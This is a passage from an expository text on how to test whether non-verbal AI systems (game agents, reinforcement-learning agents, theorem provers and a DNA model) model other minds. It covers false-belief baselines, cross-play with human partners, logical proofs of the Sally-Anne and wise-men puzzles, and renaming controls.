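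In the stories, characters leave a room one after another, and each may move an object to a different container before leaving. The question might be where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the object is. The correct answer is Jack's belief if Oliver was still in the room when Jack left; otherwise, the study counts Oliver's own belief as correct. Random guessing among the three containers would score 33%, and ToMNN scored between 56% and 79% in six settings.

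But training on single characters could easily produce a network that ignores the second name and always answers with the first character's own belief. The smallest setting has four characters and so twelve ordered pairs, and in four of those pairs the first character saw the second one leave. If the questions draw pairs evenly, this network would be right in the other eight pairs, and also a third of the time in those four, when the two beliefs happen to coincide. Its score would be 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/3), or 78%, while ToMNN scored 79%. The table below applies the same arithmetic to the other settings and also shows the score for always answering with the second character's belief. A "link" is a pair in which one character saw the other leave.

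| Characters | Links | ToMNN | Always the first character's belief | Always the second character's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% | 60% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% | 49% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% | 53% |

In every setting except the smallest, ToMNN's scores lie between those of the two rules. A network could get such scores by picking one of the two named characters, by any method, and reporting what that character believes. The pattern is the same with four containers. A larger network, with 1.1 billion parameters, did better, scoring above 80%, but always giving the first character's belief scores 84% in one of the settings.

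This means that 33% was the wrong score to beat, but it doesn't prove that ToMNN lacks beliefs about beliefs. The informative items are those in which the two characters hold different beliefs. A tester would need to score the pairs with a link separately from the pairs without one, because a network that reports the same character's belief every time would do well on one group and fail completely on the other.

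### When the best move depends on what another player saw

An agent that only plays will not say what it expects from an opponent. Its choices can still reveal it if the payoffs are right. Suppose one box holds a large treat worth R and another holds a small treat worth 1. The opponent wins any contest for the same box. It takes the large treat if it has seen where that treat is, and otherwise takes the small one. If the player thinks the opponent saw the large treat with probability p, then

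expected value of the large treat = R(1 − p)

expected value of the small treat = p

The player should go for the large treat when p is less than R/(R + 1). If the large treat is worth 2, this threshold is 2/3, so one choice shows only whether the player's estimate is above or below 2/3. The tester can learn more by changing the large treat's value. Raising it to 9 moves the threshold to 0.9, and a player that takes the small treat when R is 2 but the large one when R is 9 behaves as if p is between 2/3 and 0.9. The tester can therefore get a rough probability from an agent that outputs only moves. This method is a construction, not a published result, and it requires an agent that has learned to weigh treats of different sizes.

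The published experiments use fixed rewards and penalties. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) turned the chimpanzee feeding experiment into a gridworld with one piece of food. Their agent earned 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent could see. It also lost 0.1 points per time step. To choose well, the agent had to combine the dominant agent's position and orientation with the position of the food.

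After 20 million training steps, the best version took the food in 93.38% of cases where it should have and left it alone in 99.3% of cases where it should not have. Reporting the two figures separately is an important control because an agent that never took the food would score zero on the first and 100% on the second.

Labash and colleagues also varied the agent's view of the grid. Some versions saw it from above, as on a map, and others from their own position. The researchers first trained networks only to classify whether the dominant could see the food. This was much easier with the map view, where networks passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while those with the first-person view had reached only about 83% after twenty. But among the agents that had to walk to the food, only those with both first-person vision and first-person moves ("forward" instead of "north") did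 well.

Labash and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact off a network's internal activity, to test whether the agents registered that the dominant saw the food. The probe worked reliably on three of the four types of agent, although only one type played well. Some of the failures therefore came from difficulty in turning information into movement. A tester who looked only at the moves might wrongly conclude that the agents with a map could not tell what the dominant saw. The same mistake could happen with any domain-encoded task whose answer requires a skill that the model lacks.

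The agent's success is also open to question. Its reward depended directly on the distinction under test, and it practised for thousands of episodes on the same range of arrangements that the researchers later used to test it. The chimpanzees had no such training. Labash and colleagues therefore call their agent's ability "level 0" perspective taking, below the lowest level that psychologists recognise. An agent could also have learned the same behaviour if the dominant had been a lamp whose beam spoils food. It would have to learn which squares lie in front of the lamp, which doesn't require any idea of seeing.

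### New situations for old skills

One way around this problem is to train an agent on some situations and test it on others that require the same idea. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of this kind, also based on the feeding experiments. Two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes and may then change places. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view, so the opponent can miss a treat entirely or hold a false belief about where it is. The opponent stands closer to the boxes, so it wins any race to them. Combining the possible events, timings and positions gives 47,040 different trials.

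The task suits an acting agent, but the published tests used supervised learning. The network saw a recording of each trial and learned from examples to name the best box. When its training covered every kind of trial, it scored at least 97%. Michelson and colleagues then trained networks on all the trials without an opponent and those in which the opponent had seen everything. This training teaches the network to choose the large treat when there is no opponent and the small one when there is. These networks did not generalise well to opponents that had missed something or held a false belief.

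The networks' accuracy was nearly perfect in new conditions where the best treat was usually the same size as in training, and low where it was not. They had apparently learned which size of treat to take, and had no general way of working out what the opponent would do.

In the benchmark, an opponent with a false belief may go to the box where it thinks one treat is and accidentally find the other. This happened in 34.5% of the trials of one type, in which the opponent didn't know about the large treat and was wrong about where the small one was. A player that expects the opponent to find neither treat will choose wrongly on these trials, while a player with a crude rule may choose correctly, so testers should score these trials separately.

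In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda divided the problem among separate modules to find out which part was so hard. Some modules handle what the player sees and believes, and others handle what the opponent sees, believes and will choose. With hand-written rules in every module, the system solved every trial. The researchers then replaced modules with small neural networks that learned only from whether the player's final choice was correct.

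The module that tracks when the opponent can see was the weakest. Systems that learned this module from simpler trials scored only 40–52% (chance is 20%) on the hardest trials, which include all the false-belief trials. The modules for the player's own perception of the treats transferred almost perfectly.

The researchers also tried something close to the infants' blindfold experiment. They used one network for both the player's own reasoning and the opponent's, and in some versions they randomly hid parts of the scene from the player during training so that it would experience not seeing. Neither change consistently improved performance on new kinds of trial. The infants applied their own experience to another person, but sharing a network was not enough to make these small systems do the same.

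Cooperative games are another source of test items. In the card game Yōkai, players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) adapted the game for reinforcement learning in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*. Their agents can see which cards a partner looks at but not the colours, so an agent can learn from a partner's move only if it takes account of what the partner has just seen.

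A player may stop the game early, and hint cards earn the most points if left face down, so stopping shows how confident the player is. Suppose two hint cards are face down, each worth 5 points. Stopping now and winning earns 10 points. Waiting until somebody reveals one of them reduces that to 7, because a revealed but unused card is worth 2. If waiting makes a win certain and a loss counts as zero, the player should stop now only if it is more than 70% sure that the cards are already in order. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore count how often agents stop early and win. They also consider how long games last, since long games suggest caution and short losing games suggest guessing.

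An agent might still stop early because it has looked at most of the cards itself. A matched pair of games would control for this. In the first version, the partner begins by looking at cards 1 and 2 and moving card 1 next to card 2. In the second, the partner looks at cards 1 and 3 and makes the same move. The move suggests that cards 1 and 2 share a colour in the first version but not in the second, while the agent's own knowledge of the colours is the same in both. If the agent treats the two cards as a group only in the first version, it is using what the partner saw. This pair is a hypothetical example that Ruhdorfer and colleagues did not test.

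### Strangers, copies and people

Playing with a human partner seems to be the most direct test of whether an agent knows about people. The results are easy to misread, though, because agents that learn by self-play develop conventions that human partners don't share.

The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own and may give only a limited number of hints. Two copies of an agent trained together can come to use a hint about red to mean "play your newest card". *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that Hanabi strategies often depend on such arbitrary signals. A person who takes the hint literally will make what looks like a mistake. If the agent fails to anticipate it, that failure concerns one code and may have nothing to do with what the agent knows about people in general.

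In a simpler game, two players score if they walk through the same one of four identical doors. Each agent always picks the same door, which its training run settles on at random. It succeeds every time with its own copy and 25% of the time with an agent from another run. Averaged over many runs, it also succeeds 25% of the time with people, whatever door they prefer. The drop from 100% to 25% is not evidence of anything specific to people, since pairing the agent with one from another run causes the same drop.

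Researchers call play between separately trained agents cross-play. A tester needs an agent's self-play and cross-play scores to interpret its score with people. If the score with people is close to the cross-play score, private conventions could explain all of the drop from self-play. A score well below cross-play suggests that the agent has difficulty with people in particular, though the people may only be slower or less practised.

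Some training methods now remove many private conventions without using any human games. Other-Play shows each partner a differently relabelled version of the game during training, for example with the colours swapped, so a code based on red is useless because the partner may be looking at blue. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference player had made them, so that it cannot rely on a secret meaning. Agents trained by such methods now achieve nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi. In Yōkai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that agents trained by the same methods still did clearly worse with separately trained partners than with copies of themselves, and that the best methods in Hanabi were not the best in Yōkai. The agents in both games never met a person, so their cross-play scores, whether high or low, are not evidence of knowledge about people.

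Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020. In a preliminary trial, their Hanabi agents scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play agents did. Training that removes arbitrary codes can therefore improve play with humans without teaching the agent anything about people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes rigid conventions as a possible safety risk because people may be unable to adapt to them. It proposes a standard way to test Hanabi agents with human-like partners, since the datasets and imitation players used in earlier tests were not public.

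Overcooked is a cooking game in which two players fetch ingredients, wait for soup to cook and deliver it. Micah Carroll and colleagues used it in 2019 to test how well agents cooperate with people. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did much worse with people, and with networks that imitated people, than with those copies. Agents trained alongside an imitation of human play did better. The improvement may have come from knowledge of people, or from training with an unfamiliar partner of any kind.

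Later work has tested the second possibility by training agents with many different artificial partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 partners produced by self-play. Some come from early in training so that they play badly, and the training also encourages the partners to differ in style. The agent then plays with a network that imitates human players. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the agent trains only with artificial partners, many of which play imperfectly, and 40 people then test the finished agents in 60-second games. Training with varied artificial partners improved play with real people too.

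So good teamwork may reflect robustness to different partners. An agent that has played with slow, clumsy and stubborn machines may have learned to step aside, wait for a pot or do a neglected job itself. These habits help with a human beginner, but the agent could learn them without learning anything that is true of people and false of clumsy machines. Kitchen layouts also differ in how much teamwork they require. In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and deliver soup alone, but in other layouts a capable agent can do most of the work and earn a good joint score while hardly responding to its partner.

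*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also shows why a low score is ambiguous. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other artificial agents, which the paper attributes to differences in how well the participants knew the game. A joint score depends on the person as well as the agent. People also adapt, and a person who works out the agent's habits after two minutes will raise the score. The study therefore also measured collisions per delivery, which come closer to showing where coordination failed.

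*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a more useful set of comparisons. It includes self-play agents among its baselines and tests agents in cross-play, with imitations of human players, and with real people, who also answer questions about how the cooperation felt. Comparing the same agent across these partners can show whether humans pose a special problem for it. Some agents include a model of their partner. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network estimates the probabilities of several intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the agent uses these estimates to adapt. A tester could score the estimates with log loss, which would be a much cleaner measure than the number of soups made. However, the test would cover only the intentions the designers listed.

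Diplomacy adds competition. Seven players fight for control of Europe, all orders take effect at once, and a player often needs another's support to advance. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. An agent that finds an optimal strategy is safe whatever convention its opponent follows in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but this guarantee doesn't hold with seven players.

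In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues reported that their agent DORA, which learned entirely by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, self-play produced a way of playing that was incompatible with agents trained on human games. A later agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play but was penalized for straying too far from the moves that a model of human players would make. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus finished first and third in an Elo ranking. Both results suggest that knowing how people play was useful in this game. But Diplodocus got that knowledge from records of human games, so its success can't show that self-play would have supplied it.

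Success at modelling artificial agents does not show that a network knows about humans. The random agents in the ToMnet experiment show that an observer can know one population extremely well and still predict another worse than blind guessing would. Suppose an ideal observer has learned to expect agents that each have one favourite action, and then meets agents that mix their actions. After seeing one move, it assigns 96% probability to a repeat and about 1% to each alternative, although these agents repeat only 25% of the time. Its average loss is about 5 bits, compared with 2.3 bits for blind guessing among five actions.

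To test what an agent knows about people in particular, a tester needs a situation in which people have a habit that the game doesn't favor. Suppose records of human play show that two people who meet head-on in a kitchen corridor usually both step to their right. Stepping left would work just as well if both did it, so agents trained without human data should settle on either side about equally often. The tester watches an agent's first meeting with an unfamiliar partner, then repeats it in a mirror image of the kitchen. An agent that keeps right in both kitchens has the human habit, while one that responds to the layout will change sides.

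A single agent would keep right by luck half the time, so its success provides at most one bit of evidence. Ten separately trained copies would all keep right by luck only once in 1,024 attempts. Most testers will have just one copy, and would have to look for ten unrelated human habits in it to get equally strong evidence. This test is also a construction, and the habits must come from records that were not used to build the agent's training partners.

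## Posing questions about minds to theorem provers

A game agent can express a belief only through a move, so the tester has to build the question into the payoffs. A theorem prover takes statements as input, so the tester can write "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" directly. Several logicians have done this, and their proofs give the right answer about Sally. But someone must first give the prover rules for how belief works, so most of the knowledge about people in these proofs comes from that person rather than from the prover.

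### Sally's belief in four steps

Logicians write about beliefs by adding an operator, usually written B, to ordinary logic. If p means "the marble is in the basket", then Bp means "she believes that the marble is in the basket". Bp can be true when p is false.

A short and complete version of the Sally-Anne task comes from Braüner (2013), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*. Hybrid logic can name the point of view from which a statement holds, and here the point of view is Sally's. Let p(t) mean that the marble is in the basket at time t. Sally puts it there at time t₀ and returns to the room at t₁. S stands for "sees that", D for "deduces that" and B for "believes that", while φ can be any statement. The proof uses three general rules:

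- Sφ → Bφ. Anyone who sees something believes it.
- Dφ → Bφ. Anyone who deduces something believes it.
- Bφ(t) ∧ t < u ∧ ¬B¬φ(u) → Dφ(u). Anyone who believes something about one time, and has no belief to the contrary about a later time, deduces that it still holds at the later time.

It also uses three facts about the story: Sally saw the marble in the basket at t₀, t₀ came before t₁, and Sally does not believe at t₁ that the marble has left the basket. The prover must show that Sally believes at t₁ that the marble is in the basket.

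| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sp(t₀) | fact about the story |
| 2 | Bp(t₀) | seeing gives belief |
| 3 | Dp(t₁) | the belief persists, because nothing contradicts it |
| 4 | Bp(t₁) | deducing gives belief |

Neither Anne nor the box appears in this proof. As Braüner points out, the marble's real position is irrelevant to the correct answer. Anne's trick is reflected only in the third fact, that Sally has no contrary belief. The difficult part of the task for a child is working that out by noticing that Sally was away when the marble moved, whereas the prover receives it as a premise.

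### Putting Anne back in

Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, wanted a version that a robot could use, in which each event of the story corresponds to one formal action. He used dynamic epistemic logic, which represents a person's beliefs by the situations they consider possible. An action is a list of things that may be happening, with a record of which of them each person thinks is happening.

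Bolander's first version represents Anne's transfer of the marble as two possible events. In one the marble moves to the box, and in the other nothing happens. The first actually happens, and Anne knows it, but Sally thinks the second does. Applying this action to the earlier situation gives a new one in which the marble is in the box, but the only situation Sally considers possible has it in the basket. A program can identify her false belief from this result without searching for a proof.

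Bolander then found a serious fault by cutting two steps from the story, so that Sally never leaves the room. She now watches Anne move the marble, but in the calculation she still believes it's in the basket, because the formal action for moving the marble had her ignorance built into it. So although the first version gets the standard story right, it would fail the cases in the eight-case table where Sally sees the marble move.

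The repair makes each person's view of an action depend on who can see whom. When somebody changes something, anyone who sees that person comes to believe in the change, and everyone else thinks that nothing has happened. With this general rule, the whole story takes four lines:

1. Sally makes it true that the marble is in the basket.
2. Sally and Anne stop seeing each other.
3. Anne makes it true that the marble is in the box and not the basket.
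4. Sally and Anne see each other again.

The same rule handles a story about beliefs about beliefs. John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, then secretly watches through a window as Mary moves it to a box. The calculation correctly gives the result that Mary believes John believes the chocolate is still in the drawer. Without the general rule, whoever encodes the story would have to describe Mary's action with a diagram that already specifies who believes what about whom.

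Bolander also asked where the formal actions come from, since writing the first version of Anne's action took ingenuity. The general rule makes writing them much easier, but Bolander concedes that a machine still can't do all of it. Someone who understands the story has to decide that walking out of a room stops two people from seeing each other.

An earlier system, from *Toward formalizing common-sense psychology* (Arkoudas and Bringsjord, 2008), used the event calculus, which records when events happen and which facts they start or stop. A fact holds until some event ends it. This can track the marble, but beliefs need their own rules, which were designed so that an agent would not automatically believe everything that follows from its beliefs. The system controlled an avatar in the virtual world Second Life, and slides by Bolander (2016) list it as able to handle beliefs about the world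 but not beliefs about other beliefs.

### Three men with spots on their foreheads

The wise men puzzle is older and harder than Sally's. A king tells three wise men that at least one of them has a white spot on his forehead. Each can see the other two foreheads but not his own. The king asks the first man whether he knows if he has a spot, and he says no. The second man also says no. The third now knows that he has one. (In another version, the men are children with mud on their faces.)

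The third man can work out by elimination that he has a spot. There are eight ways to distribute spots among three men, and the king has ruled out the one with no spots. If the first man had seen two clean foreheads, he would have known that he had a spot, so his answer rules out another case and leaves six. If the third man's forehead were clean, the second man would have known from the first man's answer that he himself had a spot. The second man's "no" therefore rules out the two remaining cases in which the third man's forehead is clean. In the four cases left, the third man has a spot.

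Christoph Benzmüller wrote the puzzle out for automatic provers in *Automating Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (2009). These provers work in higher-order logic, where formulas can make general claims about properties as well as things. "b knows φ" can therefore be defined within the logic as "φ is true in every situation that b can't rule out". A general-purpose prover can then handle the puzzle even though it wasn't built to reason about knowledge.

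The axioms contain everything the men can see. One axiom is that somebody has a spot. Another is that if a has a spot then b knows it, and there is one like it for every other pair. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Public Announcement Logic in HOL* (2020) added an operator for public announcements, which removes the situations that each "no" rules out. *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge* (2021) includes a version with four wise men, in which an automated solver completes the proof from seven listed premises. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses the puzzle in a course, where automatic provers find the proof and Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, shows students how each announcement reduces the possibilities.

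Solving this puzzle takes real reasoning about what other minds know, but it tells a tester very little about whether the solver understands people. The logic assumes that everyone draws every conclusion that follows from what they know. The prover therefore accepts the third man's conclusion without hesitation, while someone who understands people well would hesitate, because a real second man might say no only because he hasn't worked out the answer yet.

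### The same proof about a notice board

The proofs would also hold if they were about something other than minds. Suppose a village notice board takes Sally's place in her four steps. S now means "somebody pins up a notice that", B means "the board displays a notice that", D means "the board keeps a notice that", and p(t) means that the bus stops in the village at time t. Somebody pinned up a notice about the bus, the route later changed, and nobody put up a correction. The same four steps prove that the board still displays the old information.

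Every rule remains plausible in this reading, and the proof is identical symbol for symbol. Replacing the names with random strings would make no difference either. Finding the proof therefore shows that a prover can follow rules about things that persist until something interferes with them, but not that it knows people are among those things.

Braüner found the same thing in another false-belief task. A child discovers that a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, contains pencils. The experimenter then asks either what the child's mother would think is inside or what the child thought before the tube was opened. These questions are psychologically different, but the same derivation works for both if its symbols are read differently. For example, the symbol for the point of view stands for the mother in one version and the earlier time in the other. The derivation also has the same structure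 as Braüner's introductory example, which concludes that it was wet on a certain day because it was raining.

A prover can also reach the wrong answer by valid reasoning if it starts from false premises about psychology. *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests* derives the typical mistakes of young children using logically correct rules. The children seem to reason from their own perspective instead of Sally's, so the error lies in how they interpret the task. A prover given the premise "people believe whatever is true" would prove that Sally will look in the box, and Lean would accept the proof.

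These encodings are still useful as control items. If a prover can't find a four-step proof when it has all the rules, its failure on a harder item may have nothing to do with what it knows about people.

### What the provers have read

Testing what a prover knows beyond what the problem states makes sense only if it could have such knowledge. A purely symbolic prover whose rules and axioms contain no psychology has no knowledge of it, so testing is unnecessary. Neural provers have also learned from data, which differ greatly from one prover to another.

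AlphaGeometry is the clearest case of a prover that learned without human examples. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained its language model from scratch on millions of theorems and proofs that a program had generated. The model guides a symbolic engine, and together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. The term "language model" is misleading here because the language consists of statements about geometry, so a tester can't mention Sally in it. A tester could at best find a geometry problem with the same logical form as hers, and a correct answer would be evidence only of what the model knows about geometry.

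AlphaProof learned from far more human material. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first trained its network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In the main stage, it learned by trial and error on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model based on Google's Gemini had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language.

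AlphaProof learns by trial and error, much as AlphaZero does through self-play, but it was also trained on mathematical text and code, from which it may have learned something about people. Mathematical text includes word problems about people who share apples and miss trains, and code includes comments that people wrote for each other. Because AlphaProof accepts only Lean, it can't be asked directly what it knows about people, so an indirect test would be worthwhile.

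Three other leading provers from 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, are language models with further training on proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover were trained with reinforcement learning, which taught DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to divide a proof into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on artificial problems and taught to correct its own mistakes. The 2026 leaderboard entry with DeepSeek V4 in its name suggests that this approach has continued.

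Some of these provers can still read ordinary language. In an experiment described below, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had to write a plan in words before its Lean code. A tester with such a prover should probably begin by asking it about Sally in English. The indirect tests become useful if later training has damaged the prover's ability to converse, or if the tester wants to know whether it uses what it knows about people while writing proofs.

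### Leaving the rule out

The designs from here on are proposals, not published tests. They all take the psychology out of the axioms and check whether the prover supplies it.

Deleting the rule that seeing gives belief would not show what a prover knows about people. Without that rule, the conclusion about Sally no longer follows, so a sound prover should fail to prove it whether it has complete knowledge of people or none. Nitpick could produce a counterexample in which Sally sees the marble in the basket but doesn't come to believe that it is there.

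The tester could instead put the missing rule in a library of several hundred others and record which ones the prover tries first. Provers normally have to choose useful premises from a library. A prover with social knowledge might try the rule about seeing first, while one without that knowledge would have to try many others.

This test fails if the rule about seeing is the only one that completes the proof. Any competent search will find it eventually, and a prover can find it quickly by looking for rules that contain both S and B. A language-model prover might write the missing rule itself as an intermediate claim, but the same weakness remains. If the premises end with what Sally sees and the goal is what she believes, the prover can work out from the goal that the missing rule must link the two.

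### Two rules of the same form

A better test allows two conclusions and provides a rule for each. Let Put(x) mean that Sally put the marble in place x, Now(x) that it is there now, and Look(x) that she will look there. The problem contains two facts:

Put(basket)

Now(box)

It also contains two rules, which hold for every place x:

Put(x) → Look(x)

Now(x) → Look(x)

The prover must show that Look(basket) ∨ Look(box), meaning that Sally will look in the basket or in the box. Either rule is enough, and the two proofs have the same length: choose a side of the "or", apply a rule and supply a fact. Swapping Put with Now and basket with box gives the same problem in a different order, so there is no logical reason to prefer either proof. But a person would choose the first rule if Sally was away when the marble moved.

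A preference for the first rule could have a trivial cause, such as a tendency to use whichever rule is listed first or the fact that "put" and "look" often appear together in text. The tester controls for listing order by using all four combinations of the order of the rules and the order of the two sides of the goal. To control for the word association, the tester adds a fact that neither proof uses: Away(Sally) in half of the problems and Watched(Sally) in the other half. People would expect Sally to look in the basket if she was away and in the box if she watched.

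Suppose the prover gives the Put rule a probability of 0.8 and the Now rule 0.2 when Sally is away. Its preference for Put is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. If it gives both rules 0.5 when she watches, the preference falls to zero, and the score is the difference, 2 bits. A prover that only associates "put" with "look" would have the same preference in both cases and score zero. AlphaProof suits this test in principle because its network proposes next steps for each state of a proof, so a tester with access to the network could compare the two rules' probabilities.

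A high score would show that the words "away" and "watched" affect the prover's choice as they affect people's expectations, but not how they do so. The Sally-Anne story appears in many texts, so the tester needs new stories with other objects and other reasons for a character not knowing something, such as a sleeping guard or a letter that arrives late. Even then, the test would measure knowledge that the prover gets from words, and a rule learned from text about absent people could produce the same result.

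A score near zero would be harder to interpret. Both proofs are correct and training rewards a prover for finishing, so even a prover that knows where Sally would look has no reason to use that knowledge here. The tester could make the choice matter by replacing each of the two facts that end the proofs with a long subproblem, only one of which is solvable. But then the prover would need to guess that the human-true rule leads to the solvable one, and it would have no reason to do so unless it had learned this from earlier problems.

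### Changing the names

The last design changes only the problem's vocabulary. The tester gives the prover Sally's problem once with meaningful names and once with random strings in place of "Sally", "sees" and "believes", then compares how often it succeeds and how much it has to search. If knowing what "believes" means helps the prover, it should do better with the meaningful names.

A tester could make part of this comparison with AlphaProof before any search begins. AlphaProof loses one point of reward for every proof step, and its network estimates the reward still to come. If the estimate is −4 with meaningful names and −6 with random ones, the network predicts a proof two steps longer for the random names, although the same proof works for both. The tester would have to switch off the feature that trains AlphaProof on variants of a difficult problem, because that training would change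 the model during the test.

Random names may slow a prover down on any subject, so the tester needs a comparison problem without people in it. The notice board problem is ideal because its proof is identical to that of Sally's problem. Suppose that renaming raises the average number of steps a prover tries from 200 to 260 on the board problem, a factor of 1.3, and from 200 to 340 on Sally's, a factor of 1.7. The second factor is about 31% larger, and a general slowdown from strange names can't explain that difference. Familiarity still could, since the prover has probably encountered many more stories like Sally's than stories about notice boards, so the tester would again need several unfamiliar stories.

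Misleading names would make a useful third condition. *When Names Disappear* (2025), a study of language models that read code, included them among its four ways of renaming variables. In the test with two rules, the tester could swap the words "away" and "watched" without changing the logical problem. If the prover's preference depends on what the words mean, random names should remove it and swapped names should reverse it.

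The nearest published experiment concerns arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, took 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from its axioms, and scrambled the names of all definitions, operations and theorems. Five models attempted each problem five times at each of six levels of scrambling, from none to completely random. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less accurate on the scrambled problems, and their accuracy varied with the level of scrambling by a statistically significant amount. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not change significantly. All five models took longer on the scrambled problems.

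Li's conclusion that the three reasoning models kept the same accuracy is a little too strong. For GPT-5, chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed about 9% of the time, so there could easily be a small effect. The slowdown is also ambiguous, because Li measured the time between sending a question and receiving the reply. A random string usually takes more tokens to read and write than a word like "add", so some of the extra time may have gone to processing those tokens. Counting attempted proof steps would avoid this problem.

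Partial scrambling sometimes did more harm than complete scrambling, and Li suggests this may be because half-recognisable names are distracting. A tester should therefore use completely random names for the main comparison. Three of the five models had no clear loss of accuracy on easily checked arithmetic, so success rates may be too coarse to reveal a small contribution from social knowledge, and search effort is a more promising measure.

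Other harmless changes affect provers too. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote 488 competition problems in about 5,700 mathematically equivalent ways. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the originals in one half of the collection and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewrites. In the other half, it solved 61.7% of the originals and 59.7% of the rewrites. Some problems went from no successes in 64 attempts to 16 in 16 after a rewrite. These figures don't measure the effect of renaming, because only about a fifth of the rewrites renamed variables and the rewrites made other changes as well. But since results on a single problem can vary this much, a large difference on one or two problems is worthless as evidence about Sally.

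The tester should also avoid problems that depend on names from Lean's library, Mathlib. According to *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), 19% of DeepSeek-Prover's failed single attempts contained a name that Lean didn't recognise, and Mathlib had changed 93% of those names since the model's original evaluation. Using an outdated theorem name is an ordinary vocabulary problem, which the tester can avoid by including every definition in the problem itself.

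### When names should make no difference

A purely symbolic prover treats "believes" and "xq7" the same way, so the renaming test should show no difference. In practice it may show a small one, because names can affect the order in which a program processes things. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) gives an example from SMT solvers, which determine whether a set of formulas can all be true together. In that example, symbols are declared in alphabetical order, so renaming a symbol can move its declaration.

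In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), rearranging groups of constraints changed a solver's running time by more than 25%. But *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026), which standardised the names and shuffled only the order of the formulas, found that the share of unstable problems was small in most categories, though it reached 12% for one solver on a set of difficult problems.

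A tester can deal with this by using many sets of random names that keep the original alphabetical order. Suppose the prover solves Sally's problem once with the meaningful names and 99 times with different random ones. For a symbolic prover, the meaningful names are another arbitrary set, so they have a 1% chance of giving the fastest of the 100 runs. If they give the fastest run on story after story, either the prover has learned something from words or the tester has made a mistake in the set-up. Running a symbolic prover through the same procedure would help to tell which.

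Some learned provers can't respond to names. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (2024) converts proofs from the proof assistant Coq into graphs in which each hypothesis is a point with connections, so renaming it doesn't change the graph. It also removes the names people chose for new hypotheses from the recorded proof steps. A model trained only on such graphs would respond the same way in every renaming test, however much it had learned from the structure of human proofs.

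## Writing tasks in the symbols of a scientific model

AlphaProof accepts names, so a tester can at least include the words "Sally" and "believes" in its input. A DNA model accepts only A, C, G and T, and no string of those letters stands for Sally. The tester has to convey the whole task by giving the model a series of inputs, each followed by the right output, and then a new input to complete. In-context learning is when a model learns a rule from such examples with no change to its weights. Nearly all the early evidence for it came from models of human language, so nobody knew whether a DNA model could do it.

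### A hundred puzzles in two alphabets

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave the same puzzles to Evo 2 and to Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. Of the 100 rules, 30 are single operations, such as reversing the string, and 70 combine two operations. For every trial, the researchers picked a random nucleotide to stand for 0, another for 1 and a third to separate the examples. If A is 0, C is 1 and G is the separator, then one example of the rule "flip every bit" is

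CACCACACACAACACAG

The first eight letters encode the input 10110101, the next eight encode the output 01001010, and the G ends the example. Qwen3 got the same puzzles written in random digits. The symbols changed with every trial, so a model could not do well just by favouring a particular letter or digit.

An answer counted as correct only if all eight symbols were right, so blind guessing would almost never succeed. But about a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones, and a model can get many of those right without knowing the rule. Breslow and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline that always gives the most common output among the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the eight models.

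| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
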